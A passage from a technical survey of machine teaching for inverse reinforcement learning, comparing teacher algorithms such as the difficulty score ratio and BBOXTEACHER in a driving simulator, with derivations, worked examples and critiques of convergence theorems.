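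A demonstration's difficulty score is the inverse of its probability under a given policy. The teacher computes this score under the learner's policy and its own, then shows the demonstration with the highest ratio of the learner's score to the teacher's. This is the demonstration with the highest ratio of teacher likelihood to learner likelihood. Zayanov and colleagues call the method the difficulty score ratio (DSR).

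The ratio depends only on how likely the learner is to copy each action along the teacher's route, so it requires less information about the learner than BBOXTEACHER, which requires knowing where the learner would end up from every starting state. It also doesn't require a reward function, so the same rule works for a learner that never infers a reward.

However, the result depends heavily on which policy represents the teacher. A blank learner on the T4 road picks each of its three actions a third of the time, so it drives straight ahead for all nine moves with probability one in 19,683. A softmax driver with a grass weight of −5 does so 46% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 9,000, and its natural logarithm is 9.1. On an empty T0 road, both drivers choose at random, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which is correct because a T0 demonstration can't teach anything.

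If the teacher scores itself with a policy that always drives straight, the ratio on T0 jumps to 19,683, even though the policy is optimal there because every action is equally good. The teacher would then value an empty road as highly as one that teaches the learner about grass. The table shows how each rule ranks the three roads, assuming a target of −5 for both grass and the high-occupancy lane.

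| Road | Usefulness | Reward gap | Log ratio, softmax teacher | Log ratio, teacher who always drives straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| T4 | 21.4 | 2.14 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| T7, no police | 21.4 | 4.28 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

With the softmax version, the ratio rule scores T4 and T7 equally at first. After a demonstration on one of them, it scores the other higher, so it alternates between the two, while BBOXTEACHER shows T7 six times in a row. Both lessons reduce the learner's reward loss by nearly the same amount. Over the two roads together, the loss is 6.4 for the blank learner and, after six demonstrations, 4.1 with BBOXTEACHER and 4.2 with the alternating lesson.

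### How the ratio recovers usefulness

Although the teacher never sees the learner's weights, the logarithm of the ratio equals the demonstration's usefulness plus a constant. Yengera and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and it follows from the soft Bellman equations in a few steps.

Suppose that actions have certain outcomes and that there is no discounting. If action a leads from s to s′, then the learner's policy satisfies

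log π_λ(a|s) = ⟨λ, φ(s)⟩ + V_λ(s′) − V_λ(s)

Adding this up along a demonstration makes the V terms cancel, except for the one at the start. (V is zero once the drive is over.) If P_λ(ξ) is the probability that the policy takes all the actions in ξ, then

log P_λ(ξ) = ⟨λ, μ(ξ)⟩ − V_λ(s₀)

The same equation holds for the target weights λ*. Subtracting one from the other gives the log ratio:

log P_λ*(ξ) − log P_λt(ξ) = ⟨λ* − λ_t, μ(ξ)⟩ + V_λt(s₀) − V_λ*(s₀)

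The usefulness of ξ contains the same inner product:

⟨λ_t − λ*, g⟩ = ⟨λ* − λ_t, μ(ξ)⟩ + ⟨λ_t − λ*, μ(π_λt, s₀)⟩

So the two quantities differ by an amount that depends on the start state and both sets of weights, but not on the demonstration. When all the candidates share a start state, the demonstration with the highest ratio is therefore also the most useful. The teacher can recover the term without knowing the learner's weights because a softmax policy's probabilities contain the relevant information about them.

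The constant has a meaning, which a little more algebra brings out. It is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target policy's drives to the learner's:

log ratio = usefulness − KL(learner ‖ target)

Here the divergence compares the trajectories the learner might take from s₀ with those the target policy might take. For the blank learner on the T4 road, the usefulness is 21.4 and the divergence is 12.7, a difference of 8.7. The plain log ratio in the table is 9.1 rather than 8.7 because the simulator discounts later steps, while the identity assumes no discounting.

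### Where the identity breaks down

Discounting is the easiest limitation to handle. If the teacher multiplies the log probability of the action at step t by γ^t before summing, the V terms cancel again and the identity is exact for any discount factor. On a ten-cell road with γ = 0.99, the last action has a weight of over 0.91, so the discounted and plain log ratios differ by less than 9% if the teacher scores itself with a deterministic policy.

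Random outcomes are a bigger problem. A driver in the left lane who steers left has an even chance of staying there. On the T4 road, a driver who steers left and stays in the lane touches no more grass than one who goes straight, so both demonstrations have the same g and move the MCE-IRL learner's weights by the same amount. But a softmax driver with a grass weight of −5 goes straight 92% of the time and steers left 8% of the time, so one lucky left turn lowers the log ratio by about 2.5 without changing the usefulness. The identity requires certain outcomes only for the actions in the demonstration. An optimal driver on T4 would never steer left here, so the identity still holds on most roads in the simulator.

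The most important limitation in the driving task is the need for a single start state. The divergence differs from road to road, so comparing roads can favour the less useful one. The following example, which is not in the paper, uses two roads with one choice each. On both roads, the learner adds a single weight to the value of the demonstrated action.

| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's weight | 0 | −1 |
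| Target weight | 10 | 1 |
| Learner's probability of the demonstrated action | 50% | 27% |
| Usefulness | 5.0 | 1.46 |
| Divergence | 4.31 | 0.46 |
| Log ratio | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The omniscient teacher selects road A, because the weight there is so far from its target. The ratio rule selects road B, where the learner is less likely to do what the teacher did. This is hard to call a mistake, because a weight of 10 produces nearly the same behaviour as a weight of 5, so much of the distance on road A has no effect on how the learner drives. But the ratio rule no longer approximates the omniscient one. In the simulator each road has its own start, so the identity gives little support to the teacher's main decision, which road to show.

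The ratio also leaves out the difficulty term, η²‖g‖², because computing it requires knowing η. The identity is therefore a good guide only while the learner takes small steps.

### The teacher's half of the ratio

A teacher who can't observe the learner can still compute its own term in the ratio. It would then start with the demonstrations most likely under the target policy, which are the easiest from the teacher's point of view. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) tested this a year before the ratio rule appeared. It derived the approach by dropping every term that involves the learner from the omniscient formula, which leaves the reward of the demonstration, ⟨λ*, μ(ξ)⟩. A learner without a teacher can choose demonstrations using its own weights instead.

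The researchers compared ordering the demonstrations by reward with ordering them by probability. The two orders would be identical if outcomes were deterministic, there were no discounting and every demonstration began in the same state, because the V terms would cancel in the same way. In the experiments, however, the demonstrations began in many different states. The researchers used three 20×20 grid worlds with 100 demonstrations each, and a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with one demonstration from each of its 81 positions. The learner saw every demonstration once, and each lesson was repeated about 200 times from random initial weights. The error is the distance between the learner's and the teacher's feature counts at the end of the lesson.

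| Task | Random order | By reward | By probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Grid 2 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Grid 3 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Hanoi | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

A fixed order cut the error roughly in half on the grids, without the teacher observing the learner. The gain on the Hanoi puzzle is less certain, because the spread in each column was 0.012 or more. The learner's step size, which was 1/t at step t, probably helped. The first ten of 100 demonstrations accounted for over half of the total step length, so the teacher's ordering determined which demonstrations got the largest steps. A learner with a fixed step size might gain much less.

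### Three theorems

Yengera and colleagues support the ratio rule with three theorems. Two of them relate the difficulty scores to the expected progress from one demonstration, measured as the fall in the squared distance between the learner's parameters and the target. If the steps are small enough, this progress increases with the learner's difficulty score and decreases with the teacher's, so a good demonstration is hard for the learner and easy for the teacher.

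The identity explains one of these results, which covers the MaxEnt-IRL learner. For small steps, progress is about 2η times the usefulness, and usefulness is the log ratio plus a constant. Doubling the learner's score while keeping the teacher's fixed therefore adds about 2η log 2 to the progress for any demonstration.

The other case is a learner that uses behavioural cloning, which infers no reward and only raises the probability of the actions it has seen. The paper calls this learner CrossEnt-BC because it minimises a standard prediction error called cross-entropy. If the learner scores actions with a linear function, the log ratio is again the usefulness minus a divergence. But this divergence adds up the differences between the two policies in the states along the demonstration, so it varies even among demonstrations that start in the same state. The ratio can therefore misrank two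 individual demonstrations for this learner, and only a statement about averages can hold in general.

According to the third and most ambitious theorem, a teacher who follows the ratio rule brings the learner's parameters within ε of the target after on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. This would match OMNITEACHER's guarantee for the weights without requiring the teacher to know the update rule. The abstract describes the conditions as mild.

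### The conditions behind the logarithm

The conditions in the appendix are not mild. With λ in place of the paper's θ, two of them are

β ≤ η_max L / ‖λ* − λ₁‖

η_max (Δ + L) ≤ ε²β² / (4(1 + 2(1 − β)z_max))

Here β, η_max and Δ have the same roles as in the proof for OMNITEACHER, and z_max is the cap on the length of the weights. L bounds the length of a part of the gradient that this assumption about the demonstrations doesn't control.

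Each condition looks reasonable alone, but they pull L in opposite directions. The cap on β needs a large L if the learner starts far from the target, while the cap on the deviation needs a tiny one. Rearranging the former and then applying the latter gives

‖λ* − λ₁‖ ≤ η_max L / β ≤ η_max (Δ + L) / β ≤ ε²β / 4

This calculation is not in the paper. It uses the conditions in the last revision, of December 2021.

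Since β is at most 1, the final bound is smaller than ε whenever ε is below 4. The theorem then guarantees fast teaching only for learners that are already within ε of the target before the first demonstration, and so need no teaching. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, for example, the learner has to start within 0.00025 of the target, 400 times closer than the lesson is supposed to bring it. The last step also drops the factor containing z_max, which would make the required distance another 37 times smaller with a cap of 20.

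The obvious repair is to make the richness assumption about the whole gradient, as Kamalaruban and colleagues do:

g_t = b_t(λ_t − λ*) − δ_t, with ‖δ_t‖ ≤ Δ

No uncontrolled part remains, so L disappears from the bound on the deviation, and the learner can start as far away as the limit on its weights allows. The rest of the proof is the same as for OMNITEACHER. The repaired theorem also has the weaknesses of the OMNITEACHER result, including the very demanding standard for the demonstrations and the possibility that β shrinks as the goal gets stricter.

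But this works only if the assumption holds for the demonstrations that the ratio rule actually picks, not just for some of the available ones. An omniscient teacher compares the distances that would result from each demonstration, so its choice is at least as good as any other available. The ratio rule uses only usefulness, so it can select a demonstration that overshoots even when a good one is available.

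Suppose the learner's error is (1, 0) and its step size is 1. One demonstration has the gradient (1, 0) and would take the learner to the target. Another from the same start has the gradient (1.5, 2). The ratio rule picks the second because its usefulness is 1.5, while the first's is 1. The learner then ends up about 2.06 from the target, about twice as far away as before.

If good demonstrations merely exist, there is a weaker guarantee for a single start state. Let G be the length of the longest gradient and b the smallest b_t, and ignore the deviations. The learner's distance from the target then shrinks quickly to about G√(η/2b), but the argument doesn't show that it shrinks further. Halving that distance requires a step size η four times smaller and a lesson about four times longer. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a distance of ε therefore grows roughly like 1/ε², apart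 from a logarithmic factor. This is an upper limit, and real lessons may need far fewer.

The ratio rule may still be fast, but the case for its speed, like the case for BBOXTEACHER's, depends on experiments.

### Driving lessons with a linear reward

In the main experiment of Kamalaruban and colleagues, the omniscient, blackbox and agnostic teachers each taught the learner that had practised on T0 to T3. The blackbox teacher had to estimate the learner's policy, so before every fifth demonstration it watched the learner drive each road five times.

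The blackbox teacher, BBOXTEACHER, came second in bringing the learner's weights towards λ*, clearly ahead of the agnostic teacher. This is a good result because BBOXTEACHER's rule contains neither λ* nor the learner's weights.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also measured the loss of reward separately on T4 and T7. The loss fell as the weights approached the target, so reducing the distance to λ* was sensible. On T7, however, the blackbox teacher did better than the omniscient one. They attribute this to the blackbox teacher's preference for the roads where the learner loses the most reward. The earlier example is consistent with this explanation, since the learner loses twice as much reward on an unfamiliar high-occupancy lane as on an unfamiliar grass verge.

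In a second set of lessons, the learner had already practised on T0 only, on T0 to T3, or on T0 to T5. In each case the blackbox teacher concentrated on roads that taught new skills. When the learner knew T0 to T3, the teacher mostly chose roads with grass, pedestrians or a high-occupancy lane. Its choices came in blocks of five because it kept picking the same type of road until it had a new estimate of the learner's policy. A teacher that saw the policy after every demonstration would presumably switch sooner, so this experiment may understate how well the rule can perform.

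The speed-up over the agnostic teacher requires tests, which the count of demonstrations leaves out. The experiment shows that a teacher can choose good roads without knowing the update rule, but not how much of the advantage comes from the reward-gap rule itself, because no other rule had access to the same estimates.

### Stuck on one road

In one experiment in the same paper, BBOXTEACHER did worse than random choice. The experiment used 25 roads, five each of types T0, T1, T2, T4 and T8. On T8, the high-occupancy lane earns +1 per cell, with a penalty of 5 if police are present. The learner had practised on T0, T1 and T2, so only grass and the T8 rule were new.

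A linear reward can't express the T8 rule, because police must carry a penalty of 5 in the high-occupancy lane and no penalty outside it. The learner with a linear reward therefore made no progress on T8, but the blackbox teacher chose T8 every time because the learner always lost the most reward there. Across all the roads, the learner ended up worse than with the agnostic teacher, which also showed it the other roads.

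Kamalaruban and colleagues then gave the learner a more flexible reward with 16 weights, eight in a linear part and eight in a squared part:

R_λ(s) = ⟨λ₁, φ(s)⟩ + ⟨λ₂, φ(s)⟩²

To see why the square is enough, suppose the linear weights are −5.25 for the high-occupancy lane and −1 for police, and the weights in the squared part are 2.5 and −1, respectively.

| Cell | Linear part | Squared part | Reward |
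|---|---|---|---|
| High-occupancy lane only | −5.25 | 2.5² = 6.25 | 1 |
| Police only | −1 | (−1)² = 1 | 0 |
| Both | −6.25 | 1.5² = 2.25 | −4 |

With this reward function, the blackbox teacher again reduced the loss of reward much faster than the agnostic one.

Kamalaruban and colleagues rightly conclude that the learner needs a reward function powerful enough for the task, but the experiment also exposes a flaw in the teacher. BBOXTEACHER responds to the size of a mistake without checking whether its demonstrations are reducing that mistake. A human instructor would give up on T8 after a few fruitless lessons and go back to teaching about grass. A teaching algorithm could do the same by tracking the reward gap on each type of road and moving on when the gap stops shrinking. This requires no knowledge of the update rule.

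The ratio rule appears to share this flaw. If the learner can't represent the T8 reward, it will keep assigning a low probability to the teacher's actions there, so the ratio will stay high. An omniscient teacher would be less prone to this flaw if it aimed for the best weights the learner could represent, because no demonstration on T8 would count as useful once the learner had reached them.

### The comparison of 2021

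Yengera and colleagues used the driving simulator again to compare the ratio rule with the omniscient, blackbox and agnostic teachers and with SCOT, the set-cover method that picks all its demonstrations in advance. This time the true reward was non-linear, because T7 followed the rule about police in the high-occupancy lane.

The ratio rule beat the omniscient teacher, which was held back by its fixed target λ*. With a non-linear reward, very different parameters can be equally good. In the squared reward from the 2019 experiment, changing the weights inside the square from 2.5 and −1 to −2.5 and 1 leaves every reward unchanged, yet the two settings are 5.4 apart. A learner close to one setting could already drive well, but an omniscient teacher targeting the other would lead it through worse policies to get there. The ratio rule compares behaviour, so it gives no reason to move a learner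 that already drives like the teacher.

This supports judging a learner by its policy, but it is not evidence that a teacher benefits from not knowing the update rule. An omniscient teacher could simulate how each demonstration would change the learner's reward and pick the best one, or it could aim for the nearest of several equivalent targets. Either teacher would be a fairer comparison than OMNITEACHER for a learner with a non-linear reward.

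SCOT also did worse than the ratio rule, which is consistent with the earlier point that a set-cover teacher is a poor fit for a sequential learner. The comparison doesn't show how much of the ratio rule's advantage came from watching the learner.

Yengera and colleagues also adapted the method to navigation tasks in which no teacher's policy is available. They replaced the teacher's difficulty score with one designed for the task, kept the learner's score, and report that this curriculum was also effective. This replacement is possible because the two scores are separate terms in the ratio, whereas BBOXTEACHER requires the true reward.

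## Estimating the learner from its answers

The blackbox teachers described so far either saw the learner's policy or had a good estimate of it. A driving instructor has much less information. The instructor can ask the student to drive and watch, but one drive is a small, partly random sample of the student's policy, and the next demonstration will change that policy.

### Testing on every road

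In Kamalaruban and colleagues' method, the teacher tests the learner once every B demonstrations by asking for k drives from every start state, and estimates the learner's policy from them. B and k are both 5 in their driving experiments, so with 40 start states, one test takes 200 drives. The teacher tests before demonstrations 1, 6, 11 and 16, so the learner drives 800 times in a lesson of 20 demonstrations. The usual measure of teaching effort counts only the 20 demonstrations. The testing interval also explains why this teacher's choices of road come in blocks of five.

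Five drives per road are enough for the easier choices. Take the blank learner from earlier, which loses 4.28 on an unfamiliar high-occupancy lane and 2.14 on unfamiliar grass. If the teacher sees one drive on each road, chance will make the grass look worse about 9% of the time. With five drives on each, this happens about once in 800 tests. (These figures are not from the paper.)

In Yengera and colleagues' test, the teacher instead places the learner in each of the 800 cells, asks k times what it would do there, and uses the fraction of answers that name an action as the probability of that action. With k = 5, each test takes 4,000 answers. This test covers cells that the learner seldom reaches on its own, but the ratio rule is sensitive to small samples. If the learner takes an action 10% of the time in a cell, all five answers will miss it in 59% of cases. The estimated probability is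 then zero, and any demonstration that takes that action there gets an infinite difficulty score. A teacher with few answers therefore has to smooth these fractions. The reward-gap rule doesn't have this problem because it adds up rewards over whole drives.

In the driving task, the teacher did nearly as well when it tested the learner less often. Yengera and colleagues report that their teacher remained competitive under several combinations of B and k. In one, it saw the exact policy only once every 40 demonstrations, yet at some later points it did slightly better than a teacher who saw the policy every time. They suggest this is possible because the greedy choice isn't always the best one. Because the exact policy corresponds to an unlimited k, this comparison shows that old information did little harm but doesn't test the effect of noisy information. If five drives per road worked as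 well, testing at this interval would take five drives per demonstration instead of 40.

### When the learner represents examples differently

In supervised learning, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), from the same group as *Iterative Machine Teaching*, had already studied a teacher who must question the learner. The teacher can't see the learner's weights, which would mean little to it anyway because the two describe the same examples with different features. It can give the learner "exams", in which the learner answers examples that the teacher chooses.

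The method depends on a simple identity. Suppose the teacher describes an example as x and the learner stores it as Gx, where G is a linear map that the teacher doesn't know. A learner with weights w then gives the answer

⟨w, Gx⟩ = ⟨Gᵀw, x⟩

The learner therefore answers every question exactly as if it used the teacher's features and had the weights v = Gᵀw. The teacher can work with this "virtual learner" instead of the real one. If the answers are exact numbers, each one gives a linear equation for v, so with eight features the teacher needs eight suitable questions.

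Yes-or-no answers reveal less. From each one, the teacher learns which side of a boundary v lies on, and it can estimate the direction of v by repeatedly halving the remaining range. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the required precision. The length of v stays unknown, because v and 2v produce the same answers.

The learner is guaranteed to come within ε of the target after on the order of log(1/ε) examples, not counting the exam questions. This requires that the teacher can recover the virtual learner accurately, can invent examples freely, and knows the target in its own features as well as the learner's loss function and step size. G must also not stretch some directions too much more than others. The teacher is "black-box" only in that it can't see the learner's features and weights, and it knows more about the update than BBOXTEACHER does.

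The guarantee doesn't extend to a teacher who must choose from a fixed pool. One way such a teacher can go wrong is by misjudging an example's difficulty, which is one of the two parts of the omniscient teacher's score. Difficulty differs between the two sets of features because it depends on the length of Gx, which the teacher doesn't know. The other part, usefulness, is the same in both sets by the identity above.

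Suppose there is one feature, the learner stores every value at five times its size, and the step size is 0.1. The teacher shows x = 1 and expects 0.9 of the error to remain. The learner stores the example as 5, so its error is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.5, which means it overshoots and ends up further from the target. The teacher can fix this by showing x = 0.2 if it can invent examples, but not if its pool contains only 1 and 2, even if an exam reveals the problem.

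The experiments compared the teacher that questions the learner with an omniscient one and found that both taught effectively. An IRL teacher has a harder task because it can't invent demonstrations and the learner answers with actions instead of numbers. But a softmax driver's randomness reveals the size of a weight, which yes-or-no answers don't. A driver who dislikes grass more touches it less often, so the teacher can estimate the weight from how often the driver touches grass.

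### One drive per round

Zayanov and colleagues let the teacher watch the learner drive only once before each demonstration. The teacher doesn't know how the learner updates its weights, but it assumes that they share features and that the learner's reward is linear in them. Each round, the teacher has to choose a road to test the learner on, infer the learner's policy from the drive, and choose a demonstration.

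To choose the road, it uses value at risk, a measure from finance of how bad a loss could plausibly be. The teacher draws 5,000 possible weight vectors for the learner and gives each a probability based on the learner's past drives. For a weight vector θ and a road s, it calculates

V_θ(π_θ, s) − V_θ(π̂, s)

where π̂ is its current estimate of the learner's policy, π_θ is the policy of a learner with weights θ, and V_θ is the value of a policy under the reward that θ defines. The difference is large if a learner with weights θ would consider π̂ a bad way to drive on that road. The road's score is the 95th percentile of this difference, and the teacher tests the learner on the road with the highest score.

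For example, suppose the teacher estimates that the learner ignores grass, but gives a 10% chance that the learner's grass weight is −5. On the T4 road, the difference is zero if the learner ignores grass and about 19.5 if the weight is −5. The 95th percentile is therefore about 19.5, so the teacher has good reason to test the learner there. On an empty road the difference is always zero, so the teacher would learn nothing from a test. If the chance were only 3%, the score on T4 would also be zero, because the method excludes possibilities beyond the 95th percentile.

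After the drive, the teacher uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the learner's weights. It starts from its previous estimate and applies the MCE-IRL update 100 times to the new drive, because it has few drives and tries to learn more from each.

Zayanov and colleagues warn that this can overfit when drives are short. A learner with a grass weight of −2 spends 21% of its steps on the grass, but about one in nine of its drives on a T4 road will avoid the grass entirely. If the teacher had correctly estimated −2 and then saw such a drive, 100 updates with a step size of 0.1 would push the estimate below −6. A learner with that weight would touch the grass in only about 2% of steps, so the teacher would probably teach something else.

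Finally, the teacher uses the difficulty score ratio to choose a demonstration from a pool of ten sampled runs per road. It computes the ratio with its estimate of the learner's policy in place of the true policy, and treats that estimate as exact. Zayanov and colleagues suggest that accounting for the estimate's uncertainty might improve the choice.

### Why old answers must count for less

Ordinary IRL assumes that all the drives come from one fixed policy. Here the learner changes after every demonstration, so the teacher's evidence describes a series of different drivers, most of whom no longer exist. The teacher therefore discounts older drives when it assigns probabilities to the possible weights:

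P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξ_k) ∝ Π_i P(ξ_i | θ)^(0.4^(k−i))

The newest drive has an exponent of 1, the one before it 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. The exponents never add up to more than 1.67, so the newest drive always accounts for at least 60% of the total. This discounting affects only the choice of road. When the teacher infers the policy, it uses only the newest drive, and older drives affect the result only through the starting estimate.

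The T4 road shows what is at stake. Suppose the teacher gives the blank learner one T4 demonstration after another, with a step size of 0.1, and watches one drive before each. The learner's share of steps on the grass falls from 50% to 29% by the fifth drive and to 10% by the twentieth. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, if the teacher estimates the current share from the drives in three different ways. (The example is not from the paper.)

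| How the teacher uses the drives | Error at drive 5 | Error at drive 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest drive only | 15.1 | 9.9 |
| All drives equally | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Older drives discounted by 0.4 | 10.4 | 6.5 |

Averaging all the drives works reasonably well at first, because a single drive is so noisy. After that, additional drives don't help much, because the average still includes the early ones, in which the learner spent half the time on the grass. By the twentieth drive, the teacher would get a better estimate by using only the newest.

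Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, derived a bound with the same trade-off. They study an observer who wants to recover the reward of an agent while that agent is still learning by trial and error. The observer groups B consecutive trajectories of T steps and treats them as the work of one policy. If the policy changes by at most ε in any state between trajectories, the expected squared error of the estimate is, with high probability, at most

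4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where |Π| is the number of policies the observer considers and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term shrinks as the group grows, because there is more data. The other two grow, because the policy has more time to change. The best group size lies in between, and is smaller for an agent that learns faster.

In their test, an agent learned to cross a 7×7 grid over 5,000 trajectories, and the observer used them in groups of 15. A new policy trained on the recovered reward earned an average of 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the original. The rough shape of the reward was visible after the first 750 trajectories.

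The method relies on the agent changing slowly, but a teacher tries to change the learner quickly. The first T4 demonstration changes the blank learner's action probabilities by about 0.07. With γ = 0.99, the first term of the bound alone is then about 28 for a group of two, although the error can't exceed 1. The bound is too loose to be useful here, but it does show why good teaching makes the learner harder to estimate.

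### Five teachers compared

Zayanov and colleagues tested their method on the 40 roads, in 16 runs that varied the roads and the learner's starting weights. They compared it with four other teachers, three of which also used the ratio rule to choose demonstrations. The table shows the average number of rounds each teacher needed to reduce the learner's loss of reward to each of three levels.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
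|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, no tests | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Original test choice and inference, without discounting | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Random tests, new inference | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Full method | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Learner's policy fully visible | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The teacher without discounting did well for about six rounds and then fell behind, much as the T4 example would suggest. It ended up slower than the teacher that ignored the learner, so a badly outdated estimate of the learner was worse than none. This teacher used the original versions of both the test choice and the inference, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by each. The inference probably did more of the harm, because the teacher that chose its test roads at random did far better.

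Choosing tests well mattered most at the start. Random tests reached a loss of 2 in 3 fewer rounds than random demonstrations, and choosing the tests saved another 5. Random tests reached a loss of 0.5 in 47 fewer rounds, and choosing them saved only 3 more, a difference that may not be reliable with 16 runs. The full method took slightly longer than random testing to get from a loss of 1 to 0.5, at 27 rounds against 24.

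A plausible reason is that there are only eight types of road. Five random tests cover about four of them on average, so a teacher that picks its tests has an advantage early on. After 25 tests, the random tester has probably seen them all. Zayanov and colleagues call the choice of tests crucial for estimating the learner's policy, and the full method produced better estimates than random testing throughout. But the better estimates led to only slightly faster teaching by the end. Well-chosen tests could keep their advantage for longer in a task with hundreds of situations.

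The full method needs 19 more rounds than the teacher with full access, so a single drive per round still leaves out a lot about the learner. To reach a loss of 0.5, the full method needs 46 demonstrations and 46 drives by the learner, 92 in total, while the random teacher needs 96 demonstrations and no drives. The totals are 38 and 36 for a loss of 1, and 16 each for a loss of 2. The method therefore saves almost nothing if watching the learner drive takes as much effort as giving a demonstration. It is worthwhile when demonstrations take more effort than tests, for instance when an expert surgeon has to perform each one but the trainee can practise alone on a simulator.

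The experiment is a limited test of IRL because its simulated learner doesn't plan ahead and its roads don't require planning. The learner uses behavioural cloning, scoring actions by the features of the next cell, while the teacher models it as an MCE-IRL learner. This mismatch is a weak test of a teacher with the wrong model, because the two learners drive in almost the same way on these roads. A driver in either lane can reach either lane on the next move, so each choice affects only the next cell. With the same weights, the two policies differ only in that the MCE-IRL policy multiplies the next cell's reward by the discount factor of 0.99. The results should therefore carry over to an MCE-IRL learner on these roads, but they don't show how the method would perform in a task where an early choice restricts later ones.

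The teacher also gets some help because its possible weight vectors all have about the same total size as the true reward weights. A real teacher wouldn't know how large the learner's weights are. The help is imperfect because the simulated learner's random starting weights are considerably larger on average.

No later paper seems to have supplied the convergence proof that Zayanov and colleagues left open. Such a proof would be hard to obtain, because the proof for the questioning teacher in supervised learning requires an accurate copy of the learner, which one drive can't provide. Even with a perfect estimate, the ratio rule's guarantee has the gaps described earlier.

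Zayanov and colleagues also suggest that the teacher could do better by discounting an old drive according to what it has taught since then, instead of how many rounds have passed. If a feature appears only on certain roads, a demonstration on other roads shouldn't change how the learner responds to it. For example, a T4 demonstration about grass leaves the learner's weight on stones unchanged, so an old drive on a road with stones is still good evidence.

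### Corrections from the learner

A teacher can keep its picture of the learner up to date by testing the learner, or the learner can point out what the teacher has missed. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied the second approach with a robot that several people take turns to teach. Each teacher knows only what they have taught the robot themselves, so their picture of it goes out of date while someone else is teaching.

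Each lesson is a pair of examples, and the teacher indicates which is better. Each pair rules out some of the rewards the robot still considers possible. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this in bits. A pair that rules out half the possibilities gives one bit, and a pair that rules out three quarters gives two. The drift, D, is the number of bits the robot has learned without the teacher's knowledge. A pair that the teacher expects to give b bits gives at least b − D. With a drift of two bits, a pair that the teacher expects to give two bits may therefore teach the robot nothing it hasn't already learned from someone else.

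In the simulations, four teachers alternated every two rounds, and the reward had 10 to 30 features. The table shows roughly how many rounds per feature the robot needed to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward.

| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The robot, without help | 1.6 |
| Teachers whose picture goes out of date | 1.1 |
| The same teachers, with corrections from the robot | 0.95 |
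| Teachers who always know what the robot knows | 0.8 |

Because of drift, the teachers needed about a third more rounds, and the corrections eliminated about half of the extra rounds. To make a correction, the robot keeps a model of what the teacher believes about it, and at the start of each turn it states the one thing it has learned that would change that belief the most. A simpler robot that summarised its average belief helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

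The effect was smaller with people. In a study where 101 participants took turns with a simulated teacher, the robot's final reward was closer to the true one with corrections than with no statements or with summaries. The standardised differences were 0.30 and 0.24 respectively, which are usually considered small. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement during the participants' own turns, corrections still did better than no statements, but not significantly better than summaries.

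The simulations assume that the robot knows exactly what each teacher believes. They also concern preferences instead of demonstrations, so the figures don't apply directly to driving lessons. But in both cases the drift occurs because the learner has changed since the teacher last received information about it.

### Teaching without any answers

Troussard and colleagues used no feedback. Their teacher's planned order of demonstrations, described earlier, roughly halved the learner's final error in feature counts on three grid worlds. The improvement in reward was smaller. On the third grid, the lost reward fell from 3.7 with a random order to 3.0 with a planned one.

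A planned order was especially helpful when the demonstrations contained mistakes. On the third grid, with 30% of the teacher's actions replaced by random ones, the error in feature counts was 0.089 for a random order and 0.025 for a planned one. Demonstrations with many mistakes tend to have low reward and low probability, so the planned order probably put them late in the lesson, when the learner's steps were small.

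Troussard and colleagues also tried a self-paced learner, which selects its own demonstrations from the full set. At each step it uses only those whose negative log-probability under its current policy is below a threshold. It raises the threshold over time, so it starts with behaviour close to its own and gradually adds less familiar examples. Nobody has to estimate this learner's policy, because the learner has direct access to it. The table compares it with a learner that used the full set at every step.

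| Task | Full set every time | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| Grid 2 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| Grid 3 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| Hanoi | 0.050 | 0.028 |

These results are for a threshold that rose in steps of 0.01. With steps of 1, the error on the Hanoi puzzle was 0.040, so the learner has to choose its step size with some care. It was also less robust to mistakes than the planned order. With 30% random actions on the third grid, its error rose to 0.063, compared with 0.14 for the learner that used the full set.

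In the last experiment, a robot arm had to carry a ball in a spoon past an obstacle and drop it into a cup. A person guided the arm through the task 33 times from different starting positions. To turn this into an MDP, the researchers grouped the arm's seven joint angles into 40 typical postures and let each action move the arm to a neighbouring posture. They presented the demonstrations in order of reward, based on how far each posture was from the others.

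After one step of learning from the planned order, the robot moved straight to the goal, while after one step of the reverse order it went through many postures first. Over the whole lesson, the planned order beat a random one, but by less than in the simulations. Troussard and colleagues suggest that the 40 postures may have been a poor model of the task and the person was probably working by intuition instead of maximising a reward.

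Neither the planned order nor the self-paced learner beat its baseline when the learner used an adaptive optimisation method, which adjusts its own step sizes. In the main experiments, the planned order had probably benefited from the learner's shrinking steps. A teacher that plans the order in advance therefore has to know something about how the learner updates, even if it doesn't need to see the learner's policy.

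## Learners that ask, act or reason about the teacher

The MCE-IRL learner is passive and treats each demonstration as ordinary evidence about the reward. Researchers have studied three alternatives. A learner that asks chooses the questions, and the teacher only answers them. A learner that acts shares an environment with the expert, so its behaviour affects what the expert can show. A learner that reasons about the teacher also draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of one example over the others.

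### Asking

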